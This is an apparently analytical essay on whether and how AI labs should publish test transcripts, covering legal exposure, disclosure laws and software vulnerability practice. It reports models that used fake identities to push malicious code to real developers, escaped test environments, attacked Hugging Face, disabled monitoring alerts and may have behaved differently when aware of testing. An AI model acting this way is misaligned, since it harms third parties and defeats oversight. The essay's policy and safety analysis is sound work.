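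The alarming headlines were wrong about when the model received the warnings, but not about how serious its behaviour was. Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment" and described the fake accounts as "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Other headlines were accurate. Deutscher wrote only that the model had tried to submit malicious code, and Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gave the rate in its title.

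What the agent believed was the hardest thing to report well. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quoted a line in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but immediately added that the agent still seemed to have treated the developers as part of the test. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, was less careful about the earlier PyPI incident. It stated as fact that the agent "mistakenly believed" it was within its guardrails, which was close to the explanation Anthropic gave at the time and dropped five weeks later.

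AISI's public report contains excerpts, rates and the wording of the edited summary. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked from unredacted transcripts, a larger group could see redacted ones, and AISI arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Two teams therefore studied the same run, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that they disagree on why newer models behaved better. The rival explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. AISI could not separate the two, because the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Someone who read only one of the reports might not have known that the question was open.

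### Would publishing less help?

Someone could conclude from these cases that labs should publish less, because vivid quotations spread more widely than their context. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a pattern of sensationalism makes people less likely to believe a real case of misalignment.

The GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 stories spread from accounts only a few lines long, and correcting them took fuller notes, experiments and code. Anthropic's July post was also a summary, and it misled readers by being too reassuring. Anthropic found the error because it could go back to the transcripts, which outsiders did not yet have.

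Cuts can also make a lab's safeguards look better than they are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of that report for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version could have judged the monitoring too favourably.

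These cases are a biased sample, because a misreading becomes known only when somebody corrects it, and corrections usually need more detail. Some errors caused by long transcripts may have gone unnoticed, especially since few people read them to the end. The argument for publishing less is strongest for a single striking quotation that a lab can't yet put in context. The lab could reasonably hold back the quotation for a few weeks while it works out how often the behaviour occurs, as long as it promptly discloses the incident.

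### Prompts, rates and notes

Publishing the prompt is probably the easiest remedy. In all the cases above, the instructions or help the model received changed what its behaviour meant. A lab that wants to reuse a test, or that worries about revealing how it got past a model's refusals, can publish only the sentences relevant to the finding. For Anthropic's incidents, most of what readers need to know about the prompt is that it described the environment as having no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag.

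A report should state a test's conditions in the same sentence as the result, and in the caption of any excerpt, so that a screenshot includes them. AISI does something similar when it labels excerpts as "cherry-picked for clarity" from a few random examples. Disclosing the conditions elsewhere in the document isn't enough. Anthropic described the conditions of its blackmail scenario, but headline writers left them out.

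Publishing rates beside excerpts helps readers judge how typical a quotation is, but each rate needs a denominator and a description of the test. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs across all models (10 of 122) and in 21% of Mythos 5's runs (9 of 43). In AISI's later set of 100 simulated scenarios, the same model tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and in Anthropic's simulation it did something severely harmful in 82%. Anthropic cautions that its simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these figures is the rate to expect in ordinary use. Rates from small samples also need a margin of error, because 3 attacks in 25 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

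Annotation takes more work than any other remedy, but it may be the most useful one for specialist material. When asked whether the GitHub maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file named CLAUDE.md in 90% of its answers as evidence that the test's designers had planted the project. This could sound shrewd to a layperson. Järviniemi and colleagues explain beside the quotation that human programmers who use Claude as a coding assistant commonly have such a file. They list 15 of these bad arguments and, for nearly all of them, print a randomly chosen example and explain why it fails.

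Annotation can also spread the lab's interpretation, as the first coverage of the PyPI transcript did. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping factual notes, such as "this server was real" or "a researcher typed this", separate from claims about motive. A lab could easily test which of these remedies work by showing groups of readers the same excerpt, some with the prompt, the rate or the notes and some without, and asking each group what the model did and how often it does it.

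## Lawsuits, confidentiality and disclosure laws

Jurors can misread a transcript as easily as journalists can, and a lawyer suing a lab will quote the transcript's most damaging line. By November 2026, California's attorney general and several nonprofits had sued OpenAI over its test incident, and members of Congress had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for their logs. A cautious lawyer would probably tell a lab to publish as little as possible, but courts can order the lab to hand over what it withheld, and a plaintiff can use any difference between what the lab knew and what it published against the lab.

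### What publication exposes a lab to

Most civil claims over such incidents would probably allege negligence. According to legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a plaintiff would have to show that the lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Transcripts from before the harm can be evidence of what was foreseeable. Suppose a model gets out of its practice machine in May without doing any damage, then causes harm in July when the lab repeats the test with the same set-up. If staff read the May transcript, it is strong evidence that they knew of the danger. If nobody read it, the plaintiff can argue that somebody should have. The July transcript is weaker evidence of foreseeability because it records what the model did, not what the staff knew.

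The same experts think foreseeability could become easier to argue as incidents become more frequent. One lab's disclosure therefore affects other labs. After OpenAI announced its incident on July 21, no developer could easily claim that it had never heard of a model leaving a test environment.

A lab's own analysis can be more useful to a plaintiff than the transcript. In a post on August 31, Anthropic wrote that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several, and that it had already described both of the alignment issues behind its incidents in earlier system cards. These admissions help other developers, but a lawyer could quote the first as evidence of carelessness and the second as evidence that the incidents were foreseeable. Much of the rest of the post describes repairs. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence,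 because doing so would discourage companies from making them. This rule less clearly protects a company's account of what went wrong.

Computer-crime law poses a separate risk. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who knowingly or intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and causes certain kinds of harm, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) told clients that a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to break into another organisation would have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex when an AI agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats a company's legal exposure as an open question. A transcript can help the lab. The instructions in Anthropic's PyPI run stated that the model had no internet access, which is evidence that nobody at the company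 intended to attack a real target.

California law may be stricter. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, brought in late September under the state's computer-crime act. LASST relies on a law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The computer-crime act still covers only those who act "knowingly", and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It may also dispute LASST's right to sue, since the January law applies to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

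In a case like this, what the staff knew will probably matter more than what the agents wrote. OpenAI has already published some of what its staff knew. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI's August report acknowledges that an internal team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in late May but that nobody escalated the matter.

Logs of a break-in can also contain data about people unconnected to the test. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's live data, and publishing that data would expose it to far more people than the break-in did. Privacy laws in Europe and California could apply to the publication even if the lab obtained the data by accident. But like passwords, personal data is fairly easy to mask.

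Contracts are a harder obstacle to publishing transcripts. A lab that hires an outside tester usually agrees to keep some of the tester's methods confidential, and a victim may share its records only on condition that they stay private. The lab can avoid the first problem by including a right to publish in the contract before the test. Anthropic could have done this in August, when it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These cover isolation, live monitoring, clear limits in the prompt, and checks that the task is solvable, but not the publication of transcripts.

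Publication also ends trade-secret protection. The law protects a secret only while its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it, and a lab can't recall a transcript once competitors have read it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI made a similar argument against a law that requires developers to reveal what is in their training data, saying its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public." Some prompts, and perhaps raw reasoning, are also valuable because they are secret, but the fact that a model broke into a company is not. A secret normally stays protected when its owner shows it to a court or regulator that has agreed to keep it confidential, so the trade-secret argument is much stronger against putting a transcript online than against letting a judge see it.

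Investors are a newer audience for what labs publish. According to CFO Dive, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced in June that they had confidentially filed to go public. A company that sells shares can be liable for misleading investors, and a half-truth may count as misleading. Lawyers will therefore want to check every published sentence, but a reassuring summary also becomes legally riskier if the transcripts contradict it.

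### Why withholding gives limited shelter

On August 4, three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company, basing their account on public reporting that included OpenAI's own description of the test. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they directed OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the break-in. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on August 24 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served one on September 30. OpenAI could not have avoided this attention by staying silent, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

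In many states, the attorney general can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testimony, before filing a suit. Private plaintiffs usually have to sue first. If their case survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. A lab can object that a request is too broad or that the material is confidential. Confidentiality usually doesn't excuse the lab from producing a document, but the judge can issue a protective order that lets only the opposing lawyers and their experts see the transcripts.

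In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. By comparison, METR received only about 1,300 test transcripts, although some of them are extremely long.

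Destroying transcripts would usually make a lab's legal position worse. A company may routinely delete old records, but it must stop once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, as OpenAI clearly could after the letter of August 4. If a party in federal court destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. State courts have their own penalties. Labs now produce hundreds of millions of transcripts, so keeping the right ones takes planning. A lab that deletes the logs of a strange run before anyone has looked at them may later struggle to prove that it did so innocently.

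Lawsuits are a poor substitute for publication. When a lab hands over transcripts under a protective order, they go to its opponents' lawyers, and the public may never see them if the parties settle. A lab that withholds a transcript can keep it from researchers for years, even if plaintiffs get it after a delay of only a few months.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company refuse to hand over certain documents. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared because litigation is expected. Neither protects the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo assessing the risk from a test run is probably privileged. The transcript of that run is not, because the test produced it before any lawyer was involved, and sending a copy to the legal department doesn't make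 it privileged.

Investigations after an incident are harder to classify. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant investigate under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report for business reasons anyway, and the bank had shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. In 2015, a court in Minnesota had let the retailer Target withhold most of the disputed documents. Target had run two investigations, one to find out what had happened and another to help its lawyers advise the company.

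Target's method would suit AI labs because the first investigation can produce a factual timeline that the lab is free to publish. Labs should not put everything into the second, privileged investigation, because an engineer who needs to know why a model escaped may be unable to read a report kept confidential to preserve the privilege.

Privilege also conflicts with outside review. A lab that shows a privileged memo to METR or a regulator may lose the right to withhold it from everyone else. Most American courts don't let a company waive privilege for one government agency and keep it against private plaintiffs. This is a good reason to keep legal advice in a separate document from the transcripts and factual timeline that reviewers receive, but not a reason to refuse them the transcripts.

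### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's company and its controlling foundation in San Francisco on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It still has to prove these allegations.

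Much of the case relies on OpenAI's own statements. The state alleges that the company misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework calls for continuous monitoring, which OpenAI allegedly failed to put in place.

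The state also cites some of OpenAI's more candid publications. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint refers to an early October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and to research published about a month later on how models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state's figures for the attack, about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 attackers, match those METR published in August. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, so its cooperation may have supplied numbers for a case against it. Lawyers at AI labs will probably consider this when their researchers want to publish unflattering findings.

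The case also concerns OpenAI's limited disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference may look worse than it is, because the 80 could include minor events or events that OpenAI was still investigating. But outsiders can't tell without descriptions of the undisclosed incidents. One line on each would answer much of this question and hardly help an attacker.

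The opening pages of California's complaint against OpenAI quote no transcripts. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. If the state's account is right, withholding the logs did not prevent the suit and gave the state another allegation to make.

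OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. His objection to the company being singled out is reasonable, as a point about fairness, but it doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27.

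The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts can count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, as a violation, and the total could be very large. This gives a lab a financial reason to correct a wrong summary quickly, as Anthropic did with its wrong figure for how long the PyPI package had been online.

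Labs that disclosed much less than OpenAI also face litigation. On November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes among its first examples an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and its footnotes cite mostly news stories. Anthropic was sued even though it had published a thousand-page transcript by then. One lawsuit is weak evidence about how disclosure affects liability, but it suggests that labs can't rely on silence to avoid being sued.

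### What Congress asked for

On August 10, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In the letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Greg Casar's office published (2026), the members ask the company to make its incident logs public and answer 17 questions by August 24. They also ask for the task prompts, the scoring incentives, and either the models' reasoning or a detailed description of it, including any thoughts about concealment.

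In their sixteenth question, the lawmakers asked how Anthropic had checked its July explanation that the models believed the internet was simulated. They noted that the published support appeared to be what the models had written, and cited Anthropic's own research showing that models often leave out of their reasoning the factors that influence them. They asked whether the company had checked the belief in any other way, such as rerunning the model under different conditions. Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation a month later, after doing this kind of test. The lawmakers had found the weak point from a summary alone, but they couldn't test it without the transcripts and the model.

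Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. It acknowledged that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and mentioned follow-up experiments without giving their results. It told the lawmakers that the safeguards on its released models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In his letter of September 2, Casar called the reply insufficient and listed the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim about safeguards while Anthropic withheld the logs.

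Casar is right that the logs are necessary, but they wouldn't be enough. An outsider with a transcript could feed the model's steps to a released version with its classifiers on and count how many steps they blocked. That would be good evidence about those steps, but a blocked model might try something else. A thorough test would therefore have to continue the run from the block, and the tester would need permission to do this with an actual attack.

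OpenAI replied on August 31 and referred the lawmakers to its presentation at Black Hat. In his office's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar complained that OpenAI, too, had failed to release the logs. He was also concerned about the limited scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He gave both companies until September 15.

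On September 9, six days before that deadline, Anthropic met much of Casar's request by publishing material that included the PyPI transcript and the results of the experiments. The transcripts of the other six runs stayed private. Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic's wider search found a fourth, so it could not truthfully have confirmed this in August. It's hard to know how much the letters contributed, since Anthropic had promised the PyPI transcript in July, but the congressional deadline probably discouraged further delay.

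The companies could refuse because a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. A committee, however, can issue a subpoena. It isn't bound by the protective orders that keep trade secrets confidential in court, and committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney–client privilege either. A lab that expects a subpoena therefore has some reason to negotiate a redacted release first.

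### What disclosure laws require

Three sets of rules apply to the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows SB 53. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

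| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes | A safety framework; with each new model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Only an authority receives | Summaries of the risks from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
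| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Much the same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Transcripts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, for the authority |

SB 53 requires only summaries of test results, so a lab can comply by publishing a standard system card. It is stricter about redactions. A lab that removes something must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI's agreement with METR did not require such explanations. But SB 53 lets a lab redact whatever is necessary to protect a trade secret, however much the public needs to know it. Anthropic's own rule for its risk report is better in this respect, because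 the company weighs its commercial interest against the public benefit.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is sensible because, without it, a lab might be afraid to publish an early interpretation like Anthropic's of July 30, even with a label saying it was preliminary.

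The incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 requires them to include a short, plain statement of what happened, but not logs. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a company during a hacking test may not qualify if it injures nobody and doesn't deceive its developer. Most of what the public learned about the July 2026 incidents may therefore have gone beyond what SB 53 required.

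The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The amendments replaced this requirement with California's approach. The original requirement would not have obliged anyone to publish a transcript, but it would have ensured that later investigators had detailed records to examine.

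Of the three, only the EU code requires something like transcripts. Each model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, such as transcripts of agent runs. The lab must also include any runs that are important for understanding a risk. Labs send the reports to the European Commission's AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and the office can ask for more random samples.

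Five samples are few enough that, if none contains a certain behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still 45%. There would be an 83% chance of the samples including a refusal if the model refused in 30% of its runs, but only a 33% chance of their including an attempt to cheat if it tried to in 7.8%. The code's strengths are instead that the runs are chosen at random and that the office can request a larger set. The public can't easily check whether it does so, because labs have to publish only a high-level description from these reports.

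### Proposals to change the incentives

A lab that publishes candidly gives its opponents evidence and gets little in return. Lawmakers could change this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in a federal bill, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would have protected developers from some civil suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors use them, provided the developers published technical documentation. Developers could have redacted trade secrets only if those secrets were unrelated to safety, and the bill would not have protected them if they were reckless.

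Immunity for labs that disclose incidents could shield negligence. If a lab were not liable for any incident it fully disclosed, it could ignore warnings for months, let its agents break into a hospital's computer systems, publish all the transcripts, and leave the hospital to pay for the damage. It would also have less reason to improve containment, since it could avoid liability for the next break-in by disclosing that too. A safe harbour for transcripts should therefore not cover the harm itself. It could cover lesser matters, such as the publication of a minor contract breach or an honest mistake in a preliminary analysis.

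Aviation offers a narrower kind of protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, and removed the names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. Labs could report near misses in the same way, such as an agent that probes the edge of its test environment but goes no further. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot reports as an individual who could lose a licence, while a lab's report passes through its lawyers. Regulators also learn about most plane crashes without relying on these reports, whereas Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, so reporting would have to be compulsory for incidents with real victims.

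The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, is a closer model for transcripts. It can issue subpoenas but can't punish anyone. Plaintiffs suing for damages may not use the Board's accident reports, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. They can therefore still sue, but they have to prove negligence from the facts. The Board may not release cockpit voice recordings, which are unusually sensitive, but it must publish the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. An investigator of AI labs could treat a test log similarly, reading all of it and publishing the passages that explain what happened. The investigator, rather than the company under investigation, would then decide what is relevant.

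An investigator without subpoena power can still be useful. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which existed from 2022 until the government dismissed its members in January 2025, depended on companies' cooperation. In 2024 it reported on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published a likely cause in September 2023 and told the Board in November that this account was inaccurate. It did not correct its public post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. A company with less to lose from refusing might never have answered. That risk is the main argument for subpoena power, and the argument is fairly strong for AI labs, which own nearly all the evidence about their own tests.

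The Transportation Safety Board's rule only partly resolves the objection about negligence. A frank internal analysis is often the best evidence that a company was careless, and plaintiffs would lose some cases if they could not use the investigator's conclusions. But without any protection, a lab's staff may write a vaguer analysis, or none. Losing some cases seems less harmful than losing frank analyses, as long as the court can still obtain the transcripts, alerts and emails. Congress could also withdraw the protection from any lab that destroys logs or leaves known incidents out of its report.

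## What software vulnerability disclosure teaches

Disclosure laws mostly leave labs to decide when they can safely publish a transcript that describes a working attack. Security researchers have faced the same decision about software flaws for decades. Most now tell the software's maker first and publish by a deadline, and they have some evidence about what happens when details come out early.

### From secrecy to deadlines

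In the 1980s and early 1990s, people who found a security flaw usually reported it to the software's maker or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group that has handled such reports since 1988. CERT/CC kept the details private until the maker had a fix. Makers had little reason to hurry because their customers didn't know about the flaw.

Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once, often with working attack code. Many used Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. They argued that attackers probably knew about many of the flaws already, that administrators could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that embarrassing vendors was the best way to get a fix. Critics replied that people could use published attacks they couldn't have written themselves. Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre made this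 case in October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through publicly known flaws. But Microsoft had released fixes for those flaws before the worms appeared, so slow installation was also to blame.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. It allowed exceptions for cases such as active exploitation or a flaw that required changes to an established standard. It still refused to publish attack code because it thought such code would harm far more people than it helped, Government Technology reported at the time.

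Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started in 2014 by giving software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Rigid deadlines will sometimes expose users like this, and Project Zero soon added a short grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. But software makers take a deadline seriously only if the team that sets it usually keeps to it.

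From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install fixes. If the maker released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 85 meant publication on day 115. Otherwise, it published them on day 90. Google Project Zero (2019), a regularly updated list of questions and answers, sets out these terms.

In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing that a flaw exists about a week after reporting it. Each announcement names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies, for example from a chip maker to a phone maker, and that those further down the chain may not know it is coming. Google Project Zero's public table, *Reporting Transparency*, lists a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline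 of January 28, but gives no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings because the announcements put pressure on makers but could also cause needless panic.

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero changed its policy again on November 13, 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers have the same kind of help, so they are more likely to find a flaw while the product's maker is still working on a fix. Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) gives the same reason for that change.

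| Policy | Deadline for publishing | If a fix comes first |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since October 2000 | 45 days | No fixed extra wait |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, new policy | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | No extra wait |
| Anthropic, for flaws reported before 2027 | 90 days | Generally 45 days after the fix |
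| Anthropic, for flaws reported from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others, 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | Generally 30 days after the fix |

An invented example shows why rediscovery matters. If there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker will independently find the same flaw, the chance over 90 days is about 14%. If models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over 90 days is 49%, and a 30-day deadline lowers it to 20%. A shorter deadline helps only if the maker can meet it, because otherwise the finder publishes an unfixed flaw two months earlier.

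Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing the details of a flaw once it is fixed. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so a further wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich is probably right about capable attackers, given that GLM-5.3 built a working Firefox attack from a published fix in 12 hours. But some attackers are less capable, and delaying a test transcript does very little harm because readers who want to check a lab's claim about its model can usually do it a month later.

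### Evidence on fixes and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known study of whether publication speeds up fixes. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq, to measure how long vendors took to patch each flaw. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts and analysed the flaws for them.

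Finders chose which flaws to publish, so this wasn't an experiment. In a simple plot of data from 2001 to 2003, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer, which is the opposite result. This is probably because finders tended to report the worst flaws privately, and makers fixed the worst flaws first. The researchers accounted for severity, but public and private flaws may have differed in other ways. It is believable that publishing flaws sped up patching, since makers had an obvious reason to hurry, but 29 days is a rough figure from a time when many makers had no regular process for handling reports.

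Publication also attracts attackers. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied records of attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks became more frequent after disclosure and then declined. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec, reported a much larger effect in 2012. They searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them, and found 18. Skilled attackers had secretly used these flaws against a few victims for about ten months on average. Publication exposed many more people to a wider range of attackers, and the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

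The evidence on attack code is less favourable to early publication. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, attackers got a head start when someone published working code before the fix, and the code didn't make companies treat the problem as more urgent. Because the sample included only exploited flaws, the study can't show how often published code leads to no attacks.

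These findings are compatible because Arora and colleagues studied the companies that write fixes, while Kenna studied the companies that install them. A description of a flaw can be enough to put pressure on the software's maker, so the person who found it can get most of the benefit of publication without releasing code. Although models have made it easier to turn a description into working code, a lab loses little by masking attack code in a transcript for a few months, because few readers need the code to judge what the model did.

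### HAWK, PHP and the December cryptography findings

Three cases from 2026 show how much the right timing depends on who uses the flawed product and how quickly they can replace it.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company gave the attack to the designers in June and published it with demonstration code on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic was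 right to publish everything, because nobody had deployed HAWK and it was a candidate in a public competition meant to expose such weaknesses.

On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack requires far too much computation for anyone to carry out, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Anthropic released the chain of thought from the session in which the model had the main idea, and quoted the researcher's prompts with their spelling mistakes. The next day, an outside cryptographer wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK and AES results were "very different in quality". Anthropic's openness suggests that raw reasoning isn't always too valuable to publish.

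The AES prompts also include a prompting technique that could be useful against other targets. The model at first insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It made progress after the researcher wrote that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. That advice is hardly secret, but readers can learn how to get more out of a model even from a transcript about a harmless target.

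The PHP flaws were more urgent. The Next Web reported that the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on October 21. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would find them first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's postmortem. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

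This case weakens Willis's 2025 argument that announcing a flaw's existence gives attackers no material help. The argument was reasonable when searching a large product took a skilled team months, but an attacker can now have many AI agents search a named product at once. Project Zero's announcements are still fairly safe, because any large product has undiscovered flaws and attackers are already looking for them. A lab should be more careful with a transcript, which might also reveal the component, the type of flaw and how long the model took to find it.

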